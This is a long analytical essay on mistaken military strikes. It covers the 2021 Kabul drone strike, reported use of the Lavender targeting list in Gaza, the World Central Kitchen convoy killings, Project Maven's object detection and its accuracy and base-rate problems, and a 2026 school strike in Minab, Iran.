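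His critics mostly object to the evidence and the lack of consequences, and few accuse the cell of lying about what it believed. The Intercept's *No Accountability in Military Probe of Kabul Drone Strike* calls the evidence "razor thin". Micah Zenko, a political scientist quoted in the article, says that after the airport bombing everyone was ready to see another car bomb, and that people in this state take mental shortcuts when short of time. A former government official who sympathises with drone crews, writing in Just Security, finds it "hard to fathom" how anyone could treat a common car, a bag and water containers as confirmation of a threat.

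National Review's *The Stunning Lack of Accountability for the Botched U.S. Drone Strike* (2021) rejects the outcome from a soldier's point of view. Its writer, who handled many short-notice targets in Afghanistan and Iraq, insists that somebody must be accountable.

The published evidence justifies following the car but not attacking it. A white Corolla at a suspected compound, during a warning about white Corollas, deserved attention. But none of the later observations was much more likely for a bomber than for a man giving colleagues a lift, and the cell did not find out what the buildings on his route were. The car spent more than three and a half of the eight hours at the compound that included NEI's office. Just Security points out that after twenty years in Kabul, the military either had no record of this American aid group's office or had not put it on a list of places to avoid attacking.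 Knowing the address would have given the cell an ordinary explanation for the passengers, the bags and the repeated stops, though it would not have proved Ahmadi innocent.

Said replied that other details linked the car to ISIS-K, but that he could not discuss them because they were classified. Those details may make the cell's belief look more reasonable. Adam Schiff, who chaired the House Intelligence Committee and had access to more information than the public, still had "serious concerns" that the published findings did not address. Neither man could reveal enough to settle the matter. Said's interviews are good evidence that the operators believed what they reported, but that is a weak defence of the method, because people affected by confirmation bias usually believe what they report.

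### Said's three recommendations

The summary of Said's report asks the military to:

1. introduce procedures that reduce the risk of confirmation bias;
2. share more information about the overall mission while an operation is under way;
3. review how strike cells check for civilians before they fire.

Said first recommended a "red team" to sit with the strike cell and argue against its interpretation. Raising doubts would then be someone's job, rather than depending on a junior analyst deciding to contradict everyone else. The second recommendation would let supporting teams see what the cell believed and question it. Said limited all three recommendations to urgent defensive strikes in cities, and reporters asked him whether he was only making "tweaks around the edges". Zenko said that investigators had made similar recommendations many times after earlier strikes.

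The Pentagon adopted at least some of this. In December 2021, according to the Department of Defense's *Pentagon Press Secretary John F. Kirby Holds a Press Briefing*, Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin approved procedural changes that McKenzie and the head of Special Operations Command had proposed in response to Said's report. They covered how staff gather, analyse and share intelligence, how they turn it into targets, and how teams communicate. The changes match the second recommendation well and the first in part. Most details were classified, and Kirby did not mention red teams or say what would change in the check for civilians. The two commanders recommended no punishments, and Austin did not order any.

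In August 2022, the Pentagon also promised measures against confirmation bias as part of a wider plan to protect civilians, but officials were still developing the policy in January 2023.

A red team's usefulness would depend on when it joined the discussion. If it had started when the car first stopped at NEI, it would have had more than seven hours to find out who worked there. Waiting to object until the car entered the courtyard would have left about two minutes to persuade a cell that was ready to fire.

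## Gaza 2023 and 2024: brief checks of machine-made target lists and a bag taken for a gun

In the first weeks of the Gaza war, which followed the Hamas-led attack on Israel of 7 October 2023, Israeli intelligence officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds approving each person whom a program called Lavender had marked as a militant, whereas the strike cell in Kabul had spent eight hours on one car. The 20-second figure comes from interviews with unnamed officers in *‘Lavender’* (Abraham 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) deny that software selects their targets.

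On 1 April 2024, Israeli officers had much longer to watch an aid convoy on drone video. They decided that Hamas had seized it, and they killed seven people working for World Central Kitchen (WCK), an American charity.

### How Lavender made its list

According to Abraham, Lavender learns from data about people the army already believes belong to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. It identifies features these people share, then scores almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to belong to a military wing. The commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli signals intelligence unit, described a similar machine in a 2021 book published under a pen name. His examples of useful features include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and often changing phone or address.

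Somebody must then set the minimum score that puts a person on the list. A lower threshold catches more militants, but also more people who merely resemble them. Abraham's sources said the list reached as many as 37,000 people and included low-ranking members.

The program also learns any mistakes in its training data. One source said that this data had included civil defence workers. Fortune (2024) repeated the detail but noted that it could not verify the unnamed officers' accounts. If developers label rescue workers as militants, the program will give other rescue workers higher scores, and nobody can detect the mistake from the score alone.

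The reported error rate of about 10 per cent comes from a test early in the war, in which staff checked a sample of several hundred of Lavender's names by hand. The army then let officers adopt the lists without requiring them to examine why the program had listed each name or to look at the raw intelligence. The error rate depends on what the staff counted as a link to Hamas, and it may have changed whenever the army moved the threshold.

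If 10 per cent of a list of 37,000 people were wrong, 3,700 people would be on it by mistake. That is not an estimate of wrongful deaths, because the army did not attack everyone on the list, and many people who were not on it died alongside those who were.

### What a 20-second check could catch

The officers told Abraham that they used the 20 seconds mainly to check that the target was male. They believed the armed groups had no women in their military wings, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake. One said it did not take long to tell a man's voice from a woman's. In the AI Incident Database's copy of the article, another source described the officers' role as a "rubber stamp".

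The table applies this check to the kinds of mistake that Abraham's sources described.

| Mistake | Would checking the target's sex catch it? |
|---|---|
| A militant has passed his phone to his wife | Yes, if the officer hears her voice |
| He has passed it to his son or brother | No |
| Two men have the same name | No |
| A policeman or rescue worker has contacts like a militant's | No, if he is a man |
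| A man has only a loose connection to an armed group | No |

The value of the check therefore depends on how many of the people wrongly listed were women. Let *e* be the share of the list that is wrong and *f* the share of those mistakes that are women. If officers remove every woman and no one else, the share of the remaining list that is wrong is:

e′ = e(1 − f) / (1 − ef)

With *e* at 10 per cent, the check would lower the error rate to 5.3 per cent if half the mistakes were women, but only to 9.1 per cent if a tenth were. Abraham gives no figure for *f*, the share of mistakes who were women. The program had learned from lists of militants who were nearly all men, so it probably marked fewer women than men by mistake, and the true improvement may have been closer to the smaller of these two.

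The size of the list does not fully explain why the checks were so brief. One officer spending 20 seconds on each of the 37,000 names would finish in about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, the checks would take about 6,170 hours, which fifty analysts working eight-hour shifts could complete in about 15 days. Ten minutes is long enough to ask who now uses a phone, though it may still be too short to settle a hard case.

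An officer who approved a name also could not know who would be with the man when the bomb fell. Abraham's sources said that the army usually attacked the men at home, often at night with their families there. The Conversation describes another program in Abraham's account, called Where's Daddy?, that alerted the army when a listed man returned home. Even if the officer had checked the man's identity perfectly, someone else would still have had to assess the danger to his family.

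### The IDF's denial

In its reply to the Guardian, which had published the same officers' testimony, the IDF denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants or predict who was one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. In a longer account that June, the IDF (2024) said that an analyst must examine each potential target independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and an operational commander then decides whether to strike. It added that a person's inclusion in Lavender cannot be the only basis for targeting them.

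The dispute is partly about words, since a database can hold scores as well as names, but the two sides also disagree about facts. Abraham cites a 2023 lecture in which the head of Unit 8200's artificial intelligence centre described a system that ranked people by their resemblance to known militants. He added that humans made the final decisions. Unless he was describing a different system, his account is hard to reconcile with the IDF's claim that it does not try to predict who is a militant. Human Rights Watch (2024), which drew on Israeli officials' statements and army material as well as press reports, also treats Lavender as a system that rates how suspicious people are.

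The IDF and Abraham's sources also disagree about whether analysts examined the targets independently. The IDF describes what its procedures require, while the sources describe what they did during a few weeks of intense bombing. Both accounts could be accurate if officers ignored the procedures or the army relaxed them. Records of how long officers spent on each name could settle this, but the IDF's statements include no review times or error rate.

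When the IDF last updated its June 2024 account, on 19 October 2026, it still denied that its systems choose targets autonomously. It was more open about speed in November 2023, when it acknowledged using "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace", according to an article in the AI Incident Database. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a legal comparison of the two accounts, notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using technology to produce targets on a large scale.

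The figures of 20 seconds and 10 per cent rest on Abraham's sources, and the Guardian's report does not corroborate them independently because it used the same interviews. The officers' testimony is detailed enough to take seriously as a description of how some of them worked early in the war, but it cannot establish an average for the whole army.

### The convoy and the missing plan

Neither the IDF's published findings on the WCK strikes nor the main outside review mentions AI. In both accounts, officers chose the vehicles after watching drone video. The outside review is DFAT's *Special Adviser Public Report on the Government of Israel's Response* (2024), which Mark Binskin, a retired air chief marshal, wrote for the Australian government. He had no power to compel evidence, but he interviewed Israeli commanders and watched 90 minutes of unedited video.

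WCK had sent the Israeli liaison office its route, details of its vehicles and photographs of its staff. The office approved the plan and sent it to the army's Southern Command. But the main operations order dealt mostly with the jetty where the food came ashore, and a separate annex, distributed hours later, covered the convoy's movements. The IDF's investigators found that these details never reached the brigade or the drone operators.

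The trucks left the jetty late, after dark. As they pulled away from a WCK welcome centre, a local guard on one truck fired into the air. A drone operator saw it, and the brigade's fire support commander, a major, concluded that Hamas was hijacking the convoy. The suspicion was reasonable because Hamas had hijacked trucks before and the major did not have the plan. WCK's policy was to use unarmed guards. Binskin could not establish how armed men came to be there, or rule out that the security firm had links to Hamas.

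At the warehouse, 15 to 20 people, including two to four gunmen, moved around the escort vehicles. The major and the brigade's chief of staff, Col. Nochi Mendel, classified the gunmen as Hamas and asked to attack the vehicles. Higher command refused because the vehicles were too close to the aid trucks, and the division commander prohibited further strikes around humanitarian convoys that night.

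This is one of the few refusals on the public record, and it lasted only until the vehicles drove off. Brigade staff then decided that the situation had changed and they could attack, which the IDF's chief investigator called a wrong reading of the order. The refusal concerned only where the vehicles were, so it did not address the belief that the men were Hamas.

### The bag and the roof markings

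As people got into the WCK vehicles to leave, a drone operator reported that a driver had put a gun into one of the vehicles. The army later said the supposed weapon was a bag (Abushamala, 2026, *Israeli commander shows no remorse for Gaza strikes*). Investigators recognised the mistake the next morning, when they studied the video again.

Foreign officials who saw a short clip of the video found it grainy. Binskin thought editing and transmission had degraded the clip, and he confirmed from the unedited version that the operators had a better picture. The distance and angle may still have made the bag hard to recognise. But the investigators could correct the mistake just by reviewing the same video without the pressure to act.

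WCK had put logo stickers on the vehicles' roofs, but the IDF's investigators found that the operators could not see them at night. Binskin mentions night video but doesn't name the type of camera. An infrared camera would have lost most of the logo, as it does other printed markings. World Central Kitchen (2026) rejects the investigators' finding and says the IDF had "full visual clarity" on clearly marked vehicles. Publishing the unedited video would let others judge whether the logos were visible.

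The operators had one clue that did not depend on the markings. When the WCK vehicles drove west, the local guards' vehicle went north, and a drone followed it for about three minutes. Up to four gunmen got out at another warehouse. Officers had counted two to four before the vehicles separated, so these might have been all the gunmen they had seen. Binskin does not say when this happened, but if it was before the first missile, the operators had reason to ask who was left in the WCK vehicles. They needed to ask this even though the supposed gun would have made it harder to answer.

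Mendel says he relied on confirmation from the drone operators. Zhang (2026) reports in *Israeli Commander Says He's "Not Sorry" For Ordering WCK Strike* that he watched the video from a control centre at the Sde Teiman base, while the operators were at Palmachim air base. The IDF's chief investigator told Binskin that staff had used only the operators' video feed to identify the gunmen as Hamas, so the operators' agreement added little independent evidence. Mendel answered "Maybe one, or maybe none" when Australia's ABC News asked him whether the strikes had killed any armed Palestinians.

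### Three strikes in four minutes

The first missile hit at 23:09, and the other two followed at intervals of about two minutes. Two survivors ran from the first vehicle to the second, and after a missile hit that one, two survivors moved to the third. Binskin thought one person likely died in the first vehicle, two in the second and four in the third.

IDF procedures required the brigade's attack cell to identify the target again before each further strike, but it did not. Binskin attributed the first death to the mistaken identification and a failure to follow the intent of the division commander's order, and the other six to this breach of procedure. The IDF's public summary, *Conclusion of the Investigation Into the Incident* (2024), described the attacks on all three vehicles as serious violations.

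A fresh identification might not have saved the six, because the same people would have looked at the same video and could have taken the survivors for fighters trying to escape. But if one had been required, someone would at least have had to ask what the latest pictures showed. Staff realised their mistake from social media about an hour later.

The army dismissed Mendel and the major and reprimanded three more senior commanders. Binskin also raised with investigators a British press report that the senior brigade officer involved had signed a January 2024 letter calling for limits on aid to Gaza. He left that matter to the military's chief lawyer. The letter may be relevant to how readily the officer suspected an aid convoy, but it does not prove that he knew whom he was attacking. Binskin concluded that the IDF had not knowingly targeted WCK.

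### A question that nobody waited to have answered

During the journey to the warehouse, the attack cell contacted the liaison office about armed men on the convoy. The liaison office could not reach the convoy directly, so it tried WCK's headquarters in the United States. Headquarters eventually got a WhatsApp message to a worker who had gone ahead to the warehouse, and he or she replied that the local guards had "fake guns". Headquarters then told the liaison office that it had made contact with WCK in Gaza and would deal with the guns once the task was complete. Binskin could not establish the exact times, but these exchanges seem to have continued after the missiles hit.

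More than two years later, the IDF gave a different account of this episode in *Criminal Investigation Decisions Regarding 5 Incidents* (2026). It said that personnel had tried for about half an hour to verify that the people in the vehicles were not WCK staff, and had failed. If so, someone had considered that they might be aid workers, and the brigade attacked without finding out. That would make the decision harder to defend, since uncertainty about a target is a reason to seek more information before firing.

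The army nevertheless found no reasonable suspicion of a crime. It cited several suspicious signs, including the vehicles' departure from the agreed route. Binskin had already concluded that their turn south played no part in the brigade's decision to attack, which came before the turn. The Jerusalem Post reported that prosecutors also relied on Mendel's belief that he was attacking Hamas, and that leaked testimony had since raised further questions about the decision not to prosecute him.

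Britain, Australia and Canada called the decision "shameful", The Irish Times' *UK, Australia and Canada criticise Israel over Gaza aid convoy killings decision* (2026) reported. A coroner in Bristol is examining the deaths of the three British victims. According to The National's *UK court could call Israeli military to give evidence* (2026), their families are still waiting for the unedited drone video, and Britain's Ministry of Defence has refused to supply footage from its own surveillance flights that day.

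An operator may have questioned the gun or the second missile, but pictures alone would not show it. Declassified Australia's *Evidence Withheld in Israeli Killings of Aid Workers* (2024) reports that Binskin watched the video without sound. It says he told the brother of Zomi Frankcom, the Australian victim, that he had been told the audio was in Hebrew and he would not understand it. The IDF has since refused to give her family the recordings.

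### No time to doubt, or no reason to

By Abraham's account, officers reviewing Lavender's lists had little chance to form doubts, because they had 20 seconds per name and did not have to open the intelligence behind it. More time would help only if they used it to read that intelligence and could reject the name without penalty. Experiments on machine advice suggest that many would otherwise accept the program's conclusion.

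The brigade had video, several viewers and far more than 20 seconds. But everyone who chose the target started from the same belief, and most of the facts against it had not reached them. The movement plan was in an annex they had not received, and the message about fake guns went to WCK's headquarters in the United States. Binskin found that people who knew the plan saw the night's events "through a different lens". Those people did not have the brigade's live view of the vehicles, so the liaison office was still asking about the guards while the brigade was firing.

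Extra minutes with the video might have corrected the mistake about the bag, but they would not have made the logos visible or delivered the annex. Binskin recommended markings that work by day and night, live communication between aid groups and the liaison office, and army access to the vehicles' GPS positions. A marker visible at night would have given the operator a reason to hesitate even if the operator could not tell a bag from a gun.

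## Project Maven: software that labels objects in drone video

Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in April 2017, analysed drone video, whereas Lavender reportedly scored people on data such as their contacts and phone use. Drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch, so Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, set up a team to automate part of the job. The team had six members at first, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan directed it, and a Marine colonel, Drew Cukor, led the daily work. They wanted software that would find people, vehicles and buildings in the video and draw a labelled box around each one.

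A screener who is unsure what an object is can type "possible". Software that draws a labelled box around the object discards most of the uncertainty, and the label usually includes no such qualifier.

### From a video frame to a labelled box

Most object detectors work in roughly the same way:

1. People go through old footage, draw a box around each object and choose a label for it from a fixed list, such as "person" or "vehicle".
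2. Engineers train a neural network on these examples. The network proposes its own boxes, and the training program adjusts millions of internal numbers until the proposals come close to the boxes that people drew.
3. In use, the network processes each new frame and produces many candidate boxes, each with a label and a confidence score between 0 and 1.
4. The software deletes every box that scores below a chosen threshold and merges boxes that overlap on the same object.
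5. It draws the remaining boxes over the video, with their labels.

Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter, revealed much of Maven's early history in a 2026 book. In an interview with the Carnegie Endowment, she compared the technology to a demonstration in which labels such as "motorbike" and "basket" pop up all over a marketplace during a James Bond motorcycle chase.

The confidence score mainly reflects how closely the pixels match the training examples, although it looks like a probability. If 100 boxes score 0.9 and about 90 of them are right, engineers call the detector well calibrated. They can test this on footage similar to the training images, but the result may not hold for a different landscape or camera angle. In 2021 the US Air Force tried an experimental targeting program that reported 90 per cent confidence but was right about 25 per cent of the time. "It was confidently wrong,"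 Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson said, in remarks that Military Times recalled in 2026. He blamed the training data.

### Where the uncertainty goes

Some doubt disappears when people label old footage to train the software. Someone who finds a dark smear has to label it "person" or leave it out, unless the list includes a label for doubtful cases. The network is then trained on that choice as if it were a fact.

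The confidence threshold removes more information about uncertainty. If it is 0.5 and three objects in a frame score 0.49, 0.51 and 0.98, the first gets no box and the other two get identical boxes. A careful screener might have called the first two "possible" and the third definite. Developers can preserve some of this difference by printing the score beside the label, but this helps only if the score is well calibrated and the reader knows what it means.

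A missing box can mislead an analyst as much as a wrong one. If a child in a courtyard scores 0.4 and the threshold is higher, the software draws no box, and the analyst may think the courtyard is empty. Software that proposes targets and software that looks for civilians before a strike need different thresholds. A high threshold makes sense for proposing targets because it reduces false alarms. A low one is safer for finding civilians because a false alarm only means the analyst has to look again.

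Video also makes weak evidence look stronger. An object that stays in view for ten seconds appears in about 300 frames, so the software can draw 300 boxes around it. But the frames are nearly the same, so a shadow that resembles a rifle in one will probably resemble a rifle in the next. An analyst who sees a steady box may feel that the software has confirmed the object repeatedly, although the boxes are based on much the same pixels and amount to one detection.

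### Rare targets and false alarms

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when what it is meant to detect is rare. Suppose 1,000 vehicles pass through an area and 10 of them are hostile pickups with a machine gun mounted on the back. The detector flags 80 per cent of the hostile vehicles and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 990. It catches 8 hostile vehicles, misses 2, and raises about 50 false alarms, so only about one flagged vehicle in seven is hostile.

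In general, if *p* is the share of vehicles that are hostile, *r* the share of those that the detector finds, and *f* the share of harmless vehicles that it flags, then:

share of alarms that are right = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

As with Lavender's minimum score, changing the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. The middle row of the table is the example above, and the other two rows are invented to show the pattern.

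| Threshold | Hostile vehicles found | Harmless vehicles flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9 of 10 | 149 of 990 | 6% |
| Middle | 8 of 10 | 50 of 990 | 14% |
| High | 5 of 10 | 5 of 990 | 50% |

The share of alarms that are right depends heavily on how common hostile vehicles are where the detector is used. If 500 of the 1,000 vehicles were hostile, the middle setting would give 400 true alarms and 25 false ones, so 94 per cent of the alarms would be right. An army may find its software excellent when testing it against a column of enemy armour, but a flag from the same software is much weaker evidence in a country where nearly every pickup belongs to a farmer or a trader.

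The example also depends on hostility being visible. Drone video may show a mounted gun, but it cannot show whom a driver works for or what he intends.

### The first years in the field

In December 2017 the team sent its first working algorithm to the Middle East for use on video from ScanEagle reconnaissance drones. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a report that after a week the algorithm could identify people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy. The Bulletin called the project's success "frankly incredible".

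That December, the software also reached US special forces at Baledogle, an air base in Somalia. They found it useless and disconnected it. According to a review of her book in Lawfare, Manson writes that it "may as well have been in a closet". Another review, *Point, click, destroy*, says that early algorithms tested in Somalia labelled clouds as flying school buses, and that in Afghanistan the next year the software mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings.

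According to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), Manson's book puts the first models' accuracy below 30 per cent in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times below 10 per cent. This may be consistent with the 80 per cent figure from the Middle East, because detectors often do well in scenes like those they were trained on and badly elsewhere, and the two figures may not measure the same thing. But anyone who had heard only the 80 per cent figure would have trusted the software's labels far too much in new terrain.

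The operators gradually came to accept the software. A Maven contractor helped them use it, and during one live raid an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom none of the screeners had seen. More than half of its detections were still wrong, according to the Lawfare review. By the end of 2018, Maven had spread to more than 60 sites, at least eight of them in Afghanistan.

### What "60 per cent correct" means

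The best-known comparison of Maven with human analysts comes from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Military Times reports that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for people. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent.

The comparison is less informative than it looks. The Kyiv Independent notes that the task drew on various types of imagery, not just drone video. Some accounts also describe the task as identifying a tank, which is larger than a rifle, and recognising a tank comes much closer to establishing a military target.

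"Correct" could also mean either that Maven found 60 of every 100 tanks or that 60 of every 100 objects it labelled "tank" really were tanks. It is unclear from the published percentages which is meant. A commander would need both numbers, because the first doesn't count tractors labelled as tanks and the second doesn't count tanks that Maven missed.

On the first reading, the figures still give some support to using the software alongside people. If Maven misses 40 per cent of tanks, analysts miss 16 per cent, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss the same tank only 6.4 per cent of the time, so together they could find about 94 per cent. Their mistakes are probably related, because a tank under trees is hard for both to spot, so the gain would be smaller. There would be no gain if analysts looked only where the software had drawn a box.

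Officials have since been more willing to publish figures about use and speed. In 2025 Vice Adm. Frank Whitworth, director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs Maven's image recognition, said that the number of users had more than quadrupled since March 2024 and that the models' latency, the delay before they produce a result, had improved by 80 per cent in a year. A shorter delay gives analysts more time to react, but it also means they receive wrong labels sooner. *The Maven Program*, a page by the contractor Everforth ECS, reports Whitworth's remarks but quotes no accuracy figure with them.

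Ihor Matviyuk, whose company builds semi-autonomous drones in Ukraine, gave a more recent estimate for a different system. He told Military Times in 2026 that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because they are camouflaged. His company leaves the final decision to a human operator. He thinks automatic targeting works better in large offensives against targets that aren't hidden, where a higher base rate of targets would also help.

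### The case for a machine that keeps watching

Supporters of the software argue, with good reason, that it helps make up for the limits of human attention. According to Trajectory Magazine, labelling and sorting imagery is tedious and leads to burnout and mistakes caused by fatigue. A detector processes every frame of a shift in the same way, and it covers the whole picture, while a person can look closely at only part of it at a time.

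*Point, click, destroy* gives the most persuasive example, in which American forces were about to launch a drone strike when an analyst noticed a shepherd walking into view. The analyst had taken 40 seconds to see him. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, the software detected him in less than a second. A missile can land in less than 20 seconds, so the delay can easily determine whether the team holds fire or kills someone.

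This was a single clip, chosen after the event, and the review does not report how many other boxes Maven drew on it. If the software had also marked every bush, the analyst might have taken just as long to find the shepherd among the boxes. Still, the example shows how software can prompt a doubt that a tired analyst might not have had otherwise.

*Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, a study by the American research organisation CNA, argues for more work of this kind. Most discussion had focused on keeping military AI from endangering civilians, but CNA considers using AI to protect them the other half of the responsibility. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* reports similar hopes, along with the objection that technology cannot replace professional judgement. A Lawfare article blames recent mistaken strikes on how the Pentagon selects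 targets and contends that the Pentagon already has the tools to use AI responsibly.

Whether the software protects civilians depends on how commanders use the time it saves. They could give analysts longer to examine each target or ask them for more targets. Palantir, the data company that built Maven's present platform, advertises its ability to produce more targets. Its chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, claimed that one person did the work for about 2,000 targets in two weeks during the 2026 war with Iran, according to Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026). If that person worked twelve hours every day, they spent about five minutes on each target. Other people may also have checked the targets, but Sankar gave no figure for mistakes.

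### The vehicle at Barisha

One night in October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the American surveillance focused on the compound. About 300 metres away, a 35-year-old farm labourer named Barakat was going home from an olive press with two friends.

Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, cites Manson's book for this account. Helicopters fired on the vehicle, killing Barakat's friends Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand.

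Barakat told the American broadcaster NPR that they had bought coffee and pumpkin seeds and "were having fun". The US military rejected his claim of harm. After NPR investigated, the military opened a second review but never released the results, according to *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), The Intercept's version of the investigation.

By engineers' measures, Maven succeeded because it correctly detected a vehicle. If the vehicle had been carrying fighters to the compound, the same detection could have saved American lives. But the detection could not show who was inside, and people had to decide that the vehicle was a threat.

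They also knew less about the vehicle than they would have if they had already been watching it. The screeners in Uruzgan had hours to see children get out and to work out where the road led. Nobody at Barisha had noticed this vehicle before the software found it, so nobody had seen it leave the olive press or stop for coffee. A detector can show a commander an object in a second, but it provides none of the earlier observations that might make an analyst hesitate.

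The published accounts do not give the time between the detection and the attack or indicate whether an analyst examined the vehicle in between, so readers cannot tell whether anyone raised a doubt. Maven's part in the attack became public only with Manson's book, more than six years later.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi also compared US strikes in Somalia during the two years before and the two years after Maven arrived there in December 2017. Maven's developers had first trained its models on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. Colin Carroll, who led the software's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars. The table shows Airwars' counts as Bot Mutiny reports them, and deaths per 100 strikes calculated from those counts.

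| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the rise in strikes. At the earlier rate of 39 deaths per 100 strikes, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The additional strikes therefore account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher number of deaths per strike accounts for the other 19 or so.

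The increase in the share of harmful strikes could be due to chance. The ratios imply about 9 harmful strikes out of 64 before and at least 31 out of 153 after. By a standard statistical test, a gap that large would appear about one time in four even if the underlying risk had stayed the same.

The American government had also loosened its rules. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities", which removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. The White House would not confirm this, and near certainty was still the stated standard at the time of the El Buur strike in April 2018. But Brig. Gen. Donald Bolduc, who then headed US special operations in Africa, told The Intercept (2020) that the burden of proof for choosing a target had "changed dramatically". Bot Mutiny cites Shabibi as saying that lower-ranking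 officers could also approve strikes and that the military used more private contractors.

The increase in strikes fits the timing of the rule change better than that of the software's arrival. The War Horse, also using Airwars' data, counts 19 strikes in 2016. If it uses the same definition as Shabibi, about 45 of the 64 strikes "before Maven" took place in 2017, so the number had already more than doubled before the software reached Baledogle. The operators disconnected the software after it arrived, so it is unlikely to have affected many of the first strikes that Shabibi counts as after Maven.

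Software that finds more targets may make frequent strikes easier, but presidents and commanders still decide how often to strike, as later years also show. The Nation's *Trump’s Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault* counts 48 strikes in Barack Obama's eight years as president, 219 in Trump's first term and 51 in Joe Biden's four years. Strikes fell by more than three-quarters under Biden even though Maven grew and improved.

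The records also have problems. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* says that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the pre-2019 information, so the collection method may have changed partway through the second period. It also gives a minimum of 91 civilian deaths for the whole campaign since 2007, counting only strikes that US forces declared or probably carried out. Shabibi's two periods alone total 104, which suggests that his analysis includes less certain attributions or later revisions.

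Shabibi concludes there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The Somali figures support that conclusion, but they do not show that AI caused the extra deaths, as a reader might infer from the headline. He acknowledges other causes and calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role from a large enough sample, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. Palantir replied that its technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but Bot Mutiny's account of the reply includes no data.

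### From boxes on video to dots on a map

Google, an early partner in Maven, withdrew in 2018 after more than 3,000 employees signed a letter opposing the work. Palantir took over, and Maven grew beyond drone video. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps worked with the project to put it into use. The resulting Maven Smart System combines drone video with satellite images, radar and written reports on one screen.

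Manson described Maven to Democracy Now! as "Google Earth for war", a map with white dots. Each dot carries information such as its coordinates, what is there and whether it is friendly or hostile. The map saves a commander from having to compare several systems, and it can bring together evidence that would resolve a doubt. For example, a radio signal from the same place might confirm that a blurred shape is a military vehicle.

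Reducing evidence to a dot also puts another step between the commander and that evidence. An analyst looking at a box on a video can see the pixels underneath and disagree with the label, but someone looking at a dot first has to find out whether it came from last night's video, an old satellite image or another person's report. Unless the system's designers keep them attached to the dot, the detector's score, a screener's "possible" and the date of the image can all be lost.

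Manson says in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026) that every US combatant command now uses the system. US forces were already using it in the war with Iran when Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defence, made it a programme of record in March 2026. That status gives it a permanent place in Pentagon planning. Feinberg also told all the services to adopt it by September. Manson told NPR (2026) that people had assured her its errors could be controlled "rather well", but she thought this claim needed continual testing.

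Outsiders cannot do that testing, and the military may lack the records it would need. In February 2024 an American air strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, and the military later accepted that it had done so unintentionally. A senior US official said at the time of the strikes that they had used AI targeting. But when Airwars (2026) and The Independent asked about the case, a spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific strikes. To learn whether the software prevents mistakes or causes them, investigators would need a record of each detection, its score, the threshold and what the analyst did next.

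## Minab 2026: an analyst's note that never reached the target database

US forces were also using Maven on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, when a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in the south of the country. The strike killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The missile was probably a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that flies to a target selected before launch, and was not fired from a drone. The target was a fixed site that American planners knew from satellite images and had on file as a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the military force that reports to Iran's supreme leader.

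Years before the Minab strike, an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. In 2026, US forces worked from that database, used Maven to organise and rank their targets, and put the targets through several human reviews. None of the reviewers corrected the outdated entry.

### The strike and the number of dead

At 10:15 that morning, Iran's state media announced that schools across the country were closing. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that a father who lived near the school went at once to fetch his 10-year-old son. He saw two relatives, aged 6 and 7, and offered them a lift, but they said their father was on his way. Ten minutes after he left, he heard the explosions. Airwars (2026) found that at least two missiles hit the school and the pharmacy next to it.

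The evidence that the missiles were American is strong. A video filmed from a nearby construction site shows a missile hitting the IRGC base while smoke rises from the direction of the school. According to KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, experts said the missile was consistent with a Tomahawk, which neither Iran nor Israel possesses. President Trump at first suggested Iran might be responsible, but within a week the US military's early assessments indicated its forces had hit the school, according to Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. By June the United States had still not officially admitted harming civilians.

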